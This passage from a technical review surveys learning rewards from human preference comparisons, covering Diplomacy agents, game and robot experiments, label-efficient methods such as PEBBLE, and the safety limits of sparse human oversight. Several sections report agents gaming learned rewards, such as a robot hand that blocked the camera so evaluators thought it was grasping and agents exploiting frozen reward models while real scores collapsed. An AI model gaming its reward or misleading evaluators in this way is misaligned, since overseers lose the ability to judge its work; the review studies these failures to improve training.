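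For example, suppose two players can attack using plan A or plan B, and each scores 1 if they choose the same plan and 0 if they don't. If everyone in a self-play population chooses B, no agent can gain by switching to A, so B is an equilibrium. A is also an equilibrium for the same reason. Agents that learned B score 1 with copies of themselves but 0 with partners who use A. With ten such choices, two separately trained populations that settled each one at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

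More computing power does not solve this, because the reward does not favor the human convention over others. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues make a comparison to language, where agents that invented a way to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Adding a human reference to the search

Starting self-play from a human-imitation policy helps only a little, because the policy can still drift toward other conventions during training. In games against a mix of other agents, DORA scored 13%, and a similar agent that started from a human-imitation policy scored 15%. A version of the second agent that kept using the original human-imitation network to propose moves during self-play scored 20%.

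Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, puts a KL penalty into the search itself. Each player maximises

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where τ is the human-imitation policy and λ does the job of β. The search runs for many rounds. In each round it estimates Q(a), the average score of action a against what the other players have done so far, and then chooses actions with probability

π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ))

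As the rounds continue, κ shrinks toward zero, which leaves π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the same reweighted reference policy as in RLHF, except that Q(a) depends on the other players, who are making the same calculation.

In the two-plan example, suppose people choose A 80% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the only equilibrium has both players choosing A about 96% of the time, so the penalty removes the wrong convention and makes the right one more reliable. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is too weak to remove the wrong convention, because if everyone else chooses B, a player will choose A only about 0.02% of the time.

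Bakhtin and colleagues then built an agent called Diplodocus, which uses an extended form of piKL in both self-play and actual games. In games, it treats the players as a mix of types with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, because some people stay closer to habit than others. It chooses its own moves after the first turn using λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a score improvement of about 0.0014 outweighs a million-to-one human preference for another move. Diplodocus can therefore account for the other players' human conventions without copying their mistakes.

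The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. BRBot had learned to play against a fixed human-imitation policy. The two Diplodocus agents differed in how strongly training kept the simulated players close to human behaviour.

| Agent | Average score | Elo rank among 43 participants |
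|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

DORA's score was close to an equal share, about average against these players, even though almost no outsider could beat it in a population of its own copies. The margins of error, about 4 percentage points, are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

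The human prior gave the agent information about conventions that it could not get from wins and losses. Other researchers have tried to train agents to cooperate with people without using human data, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that these attempts have succeeded only in simplified settings.

### Applying the language-model recipe to a game agent

In these games the aim was to win. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead used preferences to choose among behaviours people already show. Their agent played *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, using the same screen images and controller inputs as a person. Players start a match by running to one of three jump pads, which launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted the agent to use one particular pad every time.

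The training stages were similar to InstructGPT's. A network with 103 million parameters first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached a jump pad in 56% of attempts, while a random agent never did. Fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, divided equally among the pads, raised the success rate to 89%. An agent trained only on those 300 runs failed about twice as often as the fine-tuned agent.

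The researchers then recorded new attempts and trained a reward model on comparisons between them. A reward model built on the agent's own network reached over 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. One that received random projections of the images did worse at every dataset size, so imitation had also taught the network features useful for judging behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the agent by imitation again, this time on the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest. The final agents reached the chosen pad almost every time.

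The main difficulty was coverage, because the fine-tuned agent almost never reached the right pad from half the starting positions, which left the reward little to reinforce there. Without the extra round of imitation, training toward the left pad worked, but training toward the right pad reached only about 40% success after a day. Players can start from four places, two of them on the right, and only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right pad began from those two.

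Jelley and colleagues found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they trained only the network's last layer during reinforcement learning, which limited how much the policy could change. A rule, not a person, ranked the agent's attempts by which pad it reached and how quickly, so the experiment did not test the method with noisy human judgements.

Similar fine-tuning works for robot controllers that first learn from demonstrations, as in the object-picking experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. Their controller could already handle objects after learning from the demonstrations, so fine-tuning did not have to start from random arm movements. The reward measured task success, not human preferences about how the robot moved.

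### Adding preferences after reinforcement learning

Developers may already have a capable agent that learned without human data. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ALIGN-GAP, a method for changing such an agent's style with only ten recorded episodes of the preferred behaviour.

Their reward model learns to score clips from those recordings above clips of the agent, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as RLHF. Nobody compares individual clips, because the method assumes that the recorded behaviour is always better. The score then passes through a correction:

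corrected reward = score of the current behaviour − score with the original agent's actions in the same situations

The agent therefore earns extra reward only for actions that the reward model rates above what it would have done before. Training also changes the reward gradually:

total reward = (1 − α) × game reward + α × corrected reward

The weight α rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training because an agent can lose basic skills when its reward changes suddenly. In one test, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had to match a style that put ten times the usual weight on moving forward. The preferred behaviour earned about 105 points under the original reward. An agent trained directly on the reward model's score fell to about 0, while ALIGN-GAP reached about 104.

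In 10 of 12 tests with simulated walking, running and hopping robots, ALIGN-GAP came closest to the preferred style, as measured by the reward that had defined that style. A second comparison used an agent trained from scratch on the reward model's score, with the recordings mixed into its training data. Given the same total number of steps, ALIGN-GAP came closer than this agent to the preferred behaviour's score on the original reward in 10 of the 12 tests. In ALIGN-GAP, the agent learned to move from the original reward, and only the style had to come from the recordings.

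The recordings that Liu and colleagues call human data came from artificial agents. The robot recordings came from other agents trained with altered rewards, and the Atari recordings came from a public archive of a game-playing agent's training. Ten recordings were enough to move one agent toward another's style, but people vary more between attempts, and the experiments do not show whether ten recordings of a person would be enough.

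## Learning from human preferences with no pretrained policy

The agents in the game experiments had human play to imitate, an exact score to maximise, or both, but Christiano and colleagues trained agents with neither. These agents started from random weights and learned about their tasks only from comparisons of video clips. The method worked well on simple simulated robots and unevenly on Atari games, and it needed new labels throughout training.

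### How the training worked

Three processes ran at the same time:

- The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
- A program selected pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person, who picked the better clip, called a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare.
- The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and its latest version supplied the rewards for the policy.

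The reward model scored every step in a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula used the sum of those scores, so judgements about whole clips trained a model that could reward single steps. Judging time grew in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips, where people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which the time was proportional, between 1 and 2 seconds. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison.

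The reward was the average of three networks' outputs, with each network trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the three networks' predictions differed most.

The researchers also allowed for careless answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people almost never choose the worse clip when the gap in reward is large, but real people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. The training therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random:

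P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

Suppose the model scores clip A 10 points above clip B, and a labeler picks B by mistake. Under the plain formula, the loss for that label is 10, and training would distort the scores to reduce it. With the adjustment, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were collected at the start, from the untrained policy. After T steps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and a tenth after 18 million. The early labels gave the reward model a usable starting point, and the later ones covered situations that the agent reached only after it had improved.

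Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the task from the environments. An episode normally ends when a walking robot falls over, which is itself a clue to what the agent should avoid. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

The robot controllers were trained with TRPO, whose KL limit does not anchor the policy to human behaviour. The experiments in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limited each update to an average of 0.01 nats and started each run from a random policy. The limit could even cause a problem here, because a policy that changes slowly may explore too little when its reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, so the only fixed reference in their experiments was the uniformly random policy implied by that bonus.

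### Results on robots and Atari games

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included hopping, walking and swimming. Each task had a known true reward, which the agent never received. The researchers used it to measure performance and to produce synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have given more guidance, since it assigned positive values to behaviour that usually came before success. Christiano and colleagues add in the conference version that differences in the scale of the rewards or in the entropy bonus could also explain this advantage.

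On most tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. But these tasks were a fairly easy test of reward learning, because their true rewards were at most quadratic functions of quantities such as position and speed. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler method could have learned them.

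The seven Atari games were harder. The table compares agents trained on learned rewards with agents trained on the games' own scores using A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The runs with human feedback used 5,500 labels.

| Game | Result with a learned reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close to A3C with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest | Close to A3C with synthetic labels, but slower to learn |
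| Qbert | Close to A3C with synthetic labels; never passed the first level with human labels |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement with synthetic labels, but never equal to A3C |
| Enduro | Better than A3C with human labels |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score. Human labelers rewarded any progress towards passing, which gave the agent a signal much earlier. Human data helped with exploration, as it did in StarCraft II and Minecraft, but through the reward instead of the starting policy. Training may have failed on Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

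The method could also teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. If each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, the person saw at most 45 minutes of that. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the backflips it produced looked less elegant.

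In another test described by OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem by helping the evaluators judge depth. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because the evaluators were mistaken about what they saw.

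### Which components mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced one component of their method at a time, using 700 synthetic labels for the robot tasks and about 5,500 for Atari. Replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks made each comparison much less informative. Training the reward model on numerical scores instead of comparisons worked much worse on the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varied widely. In Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

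On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Matthew Rahtz, who independently reproduced part of the work, also had more success with random choice. According to *learning from human preferences*, the notes he published with his code, he trained agents on Pong with synthetic labels and on Enduro with his own labels, using one reward network and a constant labelling rate.

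Rahtz's version was still fragile. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes a very simple test in which the agent moved a dot to the centre of a square. Settings that Rahtz thought were reliable worked in only one of three repeated runs. Most of the human-label results from Christiano and colleagues come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

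### Why the labels had to continue

Collecting all the labels at the beginning was the most damaging change. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The reward model had learned only part of the goal. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won. Training on this partial reward produced a player that returned every ball, and in those rallies the reward model had little basis for rating a winning shot above another return. Human labels on the new behaviour would have supplied the missing information, since a person can easily see that scoring is better than continuing the rally.

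To succeed, an agent that starts from random weights has to abandon almost all the behavior in its first clips. A pretrained language model needs to change less. When Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for style, labels collected only on the original model's samples worked as well as labels collected throughout training. The KL penalty kept the policy near the text that people had judged. The researchers also suggest that style may take little data to learn. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with continuing labels 71% of the time over the one trained only with labels from the original model. Starting from a model pretrained to imitate humans therefore reduces the need for fresh labels but does not always remove it.

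### What demonstrations added

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The recordings stayed in its memory throughout training, and an extra loss term favoured the expert's actions in the recorded situations. This term pulled the agent towards human behaviour, although it was not a KL penalty.

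The demonstrations mattered most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. People can only compare what the agent does, so if it never reaches anything useful, their comparisons can't reward useful behavior. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A single recorded episode was often enough for a large improvement.

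Preferences also added a lot to imitation. In every game except Private Eye, agents that used both did better than agents that only imitated. In Private Eye, preference labels hurt performance badly unless the researchers also added automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. The table gives average scores for agents that had demonstrations, the full set of synthetic labels and these automatic comparisons. The last column gives scores for a similar agent trained with the same demonstrations on the real game score.

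| Game | Human expert | Learned reward | Real game score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

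Using the learned reward lowered the agent's scores a lot in Hero and Seaquest but little or not at all in Pong and Private Eye. Demonstrations lowered scores in Enduro because the expert played it worse than the agents did. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the loss term that favoured the expert's actions, scores rose in Enduro but fell in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Keeping the agent close to human behaviour therefore helped where the human played much better than the agent and hurt where the human played worse.

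Human labels usually worked no better than synthetic ones in these experiments, and they worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because labelers tried to encourage good habits instead of judging the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Similar guidance had helped in Enduro and with the Ant robot, so its effect depends on whether the habit people reward leads to the goal. Ordinary mistakes, in 5% to 10% of labels, had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge.

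### Reusing a finished reward model

To test whether their reward models had learned the task, Ibarz and colleagues froze the one from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents had a finished reward model from the first step, but they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their real score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored as good.

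Such errors also appeared briefly during normal training. When the agent began to exploit an error, labelers soon saw clips of the new behaviour and marked them as bad, and the reward model changed.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced a better original agent but a reward model that was worse for training new agents. With the longest training, most of the comparisons showed good running, and few showed the stages between failure and success. The researchers suspect this is why the reward model gave poor guidance to untrained agents.

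In a small simulated world with two rooms, averaging five reward networks removed the failures. Single networks sometimes gave very high scores to places that the first agent had rarely visited, which could lead a new agent to go there. Averaging reduced these false high scores. But it made almost no difference to the original agent, so testing only that agent would not have revealed the improvement.

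McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's rewards cannot train a new agent, the method has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward model is a training aid. This seems right for the methods that fail this way, but not all do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that adds a learned correction to an existing proxy reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards generally did well, even with longer training. The paper still advises training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policy used to make the correction. Because reward models can fail on unfamiliar behaviour, a finished one may work only alongside the agent that helped produce its data.

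### Conditions a general agent would lack

These experiments show that people can teach an agent new behaviour through a reward model even if the agent starts with no human behaviour to imitate. But they relied on conditions that would be hard to reproduce for an agent that does many kinds of real-world work.

The Atari agents in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues could practice at length, and their mistakes did no harm. Each run took 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed, and the game could be reset after every loss. A new agent with access to a company's email or a factory's machines could not begin with weeks of random actions. Leike and colleagues note that alignment gets harder as an agent has more ways to affect the world and more opportunities to cause unacceptable outcomes. A simulator could replace some of the practice, but only for tasks that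 engineers can simulate accurately.

The environments were also narrow. Rahtz notes in *learning from human preferences* that his Enduro labels covered nearly every position a car could have on the track, so the reward model may have memorised examples instead of learning a general rule. Even in Enduro, agents that Christiano and colleagues trained to drive level with other cars became confused when the background changed. A general agent would constantly meet situations that no label covered.

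People could judge a clip in a few seconds because it showed the results. The results of many real decisions are delayed or hard to see. A contract may look good for a year before a bad clause matters, and a program may run correctly while containing a security flaw. Evaluators can be fooled even on much simpler tasks, as they were by the grasping robot. For work that people cannot evaluate directly, Leike and colleagues propose using other trained agents to help evaluate it.

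Finally, people kept labelling for as long as the agent kept learning. This is affordable in Atari, where Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Later methods need fewer labels, but a general agent that learned continually would still need people to keep labelling after its release. The labels would also cover only a small part of what it did. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human or synthetic labels covered less than 1% of the agent's steps. That was enough to catch a bad habit that the agent repeated thousands of times. But people who see a random 1% of an agent's behaviour have a 99% chance of missing any single harmful action, and even when they see it, they label it only after the harm has happened.

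## Reducing the number of human labels when the agent starts from nothing

When an agent starts from random weights, people have to begin labelling before it can do anything worth judging. Since 2021, researchers have found several ways to waste fewer of these early labels, mostly by giving the agent or the reward model a better start. The reported reductions in labels are large, but most come from experiments where a program supplied the labels instead of a person.

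### Why the first comparisons teach so little

A random policy makes a simulated robot twitch, and two clips of twitching look so similar that a person choosing between them is often guessing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) adds that such a policy visits few different situations, so even careful answers cover little of the task. The behaviour people most want to reward has usually not happened yet. If one clip in 1,000 shows a robot hand touching a drawer handle, 100 comparisons of randomly chosen clips have only an 18% chance of including such a clip.

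When a task has several stages, people cannot give useful feedback on a stage until the agent has learned to reach it. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of a robot that has to move a block. People cannot give feedback on where the robot puts the block until it has learned to grasp the block. InstructGPT's labelers did not have this problem, because the model they judged could already write readable answers.

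### What 1,000 labels can specify

A choice between two clips has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A thousand comparisons carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The real figure is lower. If a labeler gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the limit falls to 0.53 bits per comparison. If the reward model can already predict the answer with 90% accuracy, the answer adds at most 0.47 bits on average. If both clips show the agent twitching and the labeler guesses, the answer adds nothing, because it doesn't depend on what the labeler wants.

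Whether 1,000 bits are enough depends on how much the designers already know about the reward. Suppose they know that it is a weighted sum of ten measurements, such as speed and height, and that each weight takes one of 100 values. Choosing the weights requires 10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66 bits, so 1,000 good labels are plenty. Now suppose that 40 yes/no facts describe a household robot's situation, and that any combination could be good or bad. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and 1,000 labels can settle about one in a billion of them. The reward model has to fill in the rest by treating similar situations alike, and the labels do not determine which similarities it uses.

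Rare exceptions are especially hard to teach. Identifying one forbidden situation among a million takes only 20 yes-or-no questions if each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Comparisons of recorded clips are rarely that efficient, because a clip without the forbidden situation provides no direct evidence about it. A pretrained language model needs fewer labels because it has already learned many of the distinctions people care about.

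### How PEBBLE prepares the agent for its first labels

PEBBLE postpones the first question until the agent has something to show. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent trains on a reward for novelty. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, which is high when the agent spreads its time over many different situations. Nobody can calculate this entropy exactly for a robot, so Lee and colleagues use an approximation:

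novelty reward = ln(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among stored states)

A state ten times as far from its neighbours gives the agent 2.3 more reward. The agent therefore learns a wide range of movements, so the first clips people see differ enough to compare.

Then, at regular intervals, a program draws a large batch of clip pairs and selects for labelling those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50/50. The labels train three reward networks, much as in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method.

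Christiano and colleagues trained their robots with TRPO, which learns from experience gathered with the current policy and then discards that experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, so it can keep learning from experience gathered by older versions of the policy. The only fixed reference policy is still the uniformly random one, which SAC's entropy bonus pulls the policy toward.

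Reusing old experience causes a problem because the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the reward model. Suppose an early version gave 0.8 to falling forward, which looked a little like running, and later labels lowered this to 0.1. The agent would keep learning to fall from the old records. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling greatly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further.

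Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave PEBBLE 1,400, 700 or 400 labels and Preference PPO 2,100 or 1,400. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. Christiano and colleagues had needed only 700 labels for good results, but on different tasks, so we can't tell from the raw counts how many labels PEBBLE saves.

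Robot-arm tasks needed far more labels. On Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, PEBBLE's budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 labels, all supplied by a program rather than by people. At the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors took, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

In a smaller set of experiments, the researchers did the labeling themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They also used 200 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward while walking on one. These results show that a person can steer such an agent in under an hour, although the labelers knew the method well and the evidence consists of videos.

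### Other sources of information for the reward model

Later methods build on PEBBLE by finding training information that doesn't require more human labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model's confident predictions as extra labels. When the model predicts a preference with more than 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks), SURF trains on the prediction as if a labeler had given it. These pseudo-labels contain nothing new about what people want, but they make the model apply its judgements consistently to a large amount of unlabelled behaviour. SURF also trains on slightly shortened versions of each labelled clip. With 400 labels on a window-opening task, it matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. The confidence threshold matters because a wrong pseudo-label reinforces the model's error, and performance fell when Park and colleagues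 lowered the threshold to 95%.

RUNE, the method of Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changes what the agent explores. It adds a bonus for disagreement among the three reward networks:

total reward = average of the networks' scores + w × standard deviation of their scores

If the networks score an action at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The bonus leads the agent towards behaviour on which new labels would be informative, and the weight w shrinks during training. With 10,000 labels on a task of sweeping an object into a target, RUNE raised PEBBLE's success rate from 80% to 100%. On a door-unlocking task with 2,500 labels, success rose from 64% to 80%, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 40 points for both methods, so the gain could be due to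 chance.

Hejna and Sadigh instead train the reward model on other tasks first. Their method searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on new labels produce a good reward model. When new labels arrive, the model returns to those starting weights and trains again on all the labels for the new task. After training on ten earlier tasks, the method solved almost all of six new ones with nearly 100% success, using a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. However, the ten earlier tasks also needed labels, which they generated from known rewards. The method therefore reduces the number of labels for a developer who teaches many related tasks, but not for the first task.

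Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, record 50,000 steps of a random policy and label every step with the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these steps before anyone compares clips, so it starts out giving low scores to random behaviour. The agent also trains briefly on the same data, which changes its behaviour before the first comparison. Some of the labels are wrong, but random behaviour usually earns so little reward that the errors are small. The researchers added this step to four existing methods, including PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and tested each on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly harmed it.

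A rough initial reward can serve a similar purpose. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) add a learned correction to a reward that exists before training, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object. The agent moves toward the object from the start, so its behaviour is easier for people to judge. On a button-pressing task, an agent whose reward model learned first from demonstrations and then from preferences levelled off at 20% success. Success reached 100% when they kept the demonstration reward fixed and learned only a correction to it.

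Choosing better questions has helped less consistently. Selecting uncertain comparisons helped PEBBLE on the four-legged robot but made little difference on easier walking and running tasks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a newer selection method was at least as good as the alternatives on most of 12 tasks, but it did so badly on two that its overall results looked worse than those of random selection. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives theoretical guarantees for a method that chooses informative questions in batches, so that several people could answer at once. *SENIOR* (2025) chooses clips whose motions are easy to tell apart, to make labeling easier.

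### What happens when the teacher makes mistakes

Most of these experiments use a scripted teacher, a program that calculates synthetic labels from the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less perfect versions:

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
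| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Equal | Calls clips with similar rewards equally good |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |

The myopic teacher multiplies each step's weight by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight.

PEBBLE and Preference PPO both learned fairly well from correct labels but often did badly when teachers gave wrong ones. Letting teachers answer "equal" or "skip" did not cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot it worked even better than requiring a choice every time. Forcing a labeler to choose between two clips of a twitching robot may therefore be worse than letting the labeler decline.

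In the *B-Pref* experiments, adding the 2017 method's allowance for careless answers to PEBBLE helped only marginally. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents were less sensitive to wrong labels, perhaps because they also had demonstrations.

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated 100 annotators with different habits and error rates of up to 20%. They stabilised training by adding a KL term inside the reward model. The term keeps the model's internal description of each situation close to a fixed bell curve, which narrows the range of its scores. This recovered much of the performance that PEBBLE lost to the unreliable labels. These annotators also worked from the true reward, so their errors were random departures from a correct answer. Real labelers can all misunderstand a situation in the same way, as they did when a robot hand only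 appeared to grasp an object.

### Scripted teachers and real people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding language models and pure theory. Fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts. Papers from 2026 still use simulated labels. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* use only perfect synthetic labels, though a separate test uses crowd-sourced ones. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses scripted labelers with the kinds of noise from *B-Pref*.

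Scripted teachers are useful because they label clips instantly, and a known reward makes it possible to measure success and repeat a run ten times. But they make results look better than they would with human labels, most of all during the cold start. Suppose two clips of twitching have true rewards of 0.013 and 0.012. An oracle script always picks the first, while a person would see no difference and have to guess, so the script's early labels are more informative than a person's would be.

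The true rewards in these benchmarks also tend to give partial credit, for example when a hand moves closer to an object. Experts designed these rewards to make learning easy, so the scripted labels based on them also make learning easier for the agent. The researchers then score the finished agent with the same reward that produced the labels, so the test cannot detect a difference between what labelers reward and what designers want.

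People also judge things that a script ignores. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that labelers' preferences depended on how capable they believed the agent to be, and that changing those beliefs could change the preferences.

The most informative recent test with real labelers is the user study by Muslimani and Taylor. Sixteen participants, three of them from outside computer science, trained agents to swing up and balance a pole. Seven used a simple pendulum, with 40 comparisons per run, and twelve used a pole attached to a moving cart, with 48. In both tasks, adding the random-policy data to PEBBLE significantly improved either the final score or learning over the whole run. On the cart task, the method did about as well with people as with a scripted teacher.

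This is good evidence that non-experts can use the method, but the tasks were easy to judge. The researchers chose them because a few labels were enough, and they told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher. That advice is already close to a reward function, and it also helped with the cold start by giving people a way to compare two poor attempts.

Other researchers are changing how people give feedback. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one for comparing pairs of clips and one for comparing groups. They rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, but the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people score an agent as it acts. The method converts nearby scores into comparisons and trains a separate reward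 model for each person. These models then vote on which clip is better, and a combined reward model is used to train the agent after people stop scoring.

### Why exploration is also a safety problem

An agent with no behavioural prior has no reason to avoid a harmful action until it has tried that action or something similar. Suppose one of ten available actions would break something. A random policy has only a 0.5% chance of avoiding it for 50 steps, while a pretrained policy that gave it a one-in-a-million probability at each step would have a 99.995% chance. However, the pretrained policy would also rarely try useful actions to which it gave similarly low probabilities.

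Methods that save labels can make training more dangerous. PEBBLE rewards novelty before anyone has expressed a preference, so the agent can be rewarded for smashing a glass just as it is for opening a drawer. RUNE gives a bonus for behaviour on which the reward networks disagree, which is often behaviour that nobody has judged. Both methods are sensible in a simulator but risky on a real robot.

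Labels may also fail to show how bad an outcome is. PEBBLE limits the score for each step to between −1 and 1. A 50-step clip with one disastrous step at −1 and 49 excellent steps at 1 totals 48, while a safe clip with 0.9 at every step totals only 45. The reward model can rank the disastrous clip lower only if it also lowers the scores of other steps in that clip, such as those that show the damage afterwards. Labelling all random behaviour with the lowest reward has a related weakness, since harmless twitching and serious damage get the same score.

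Even accurate labels can encourage risks that the agent cannot handle. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A labeler who assumes perfect driving will prefer the short road, but an agent that is still learning may drive off the edge. They prove, for a simplified setting, that if the labeler misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected total reward, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 times the labeler's error.

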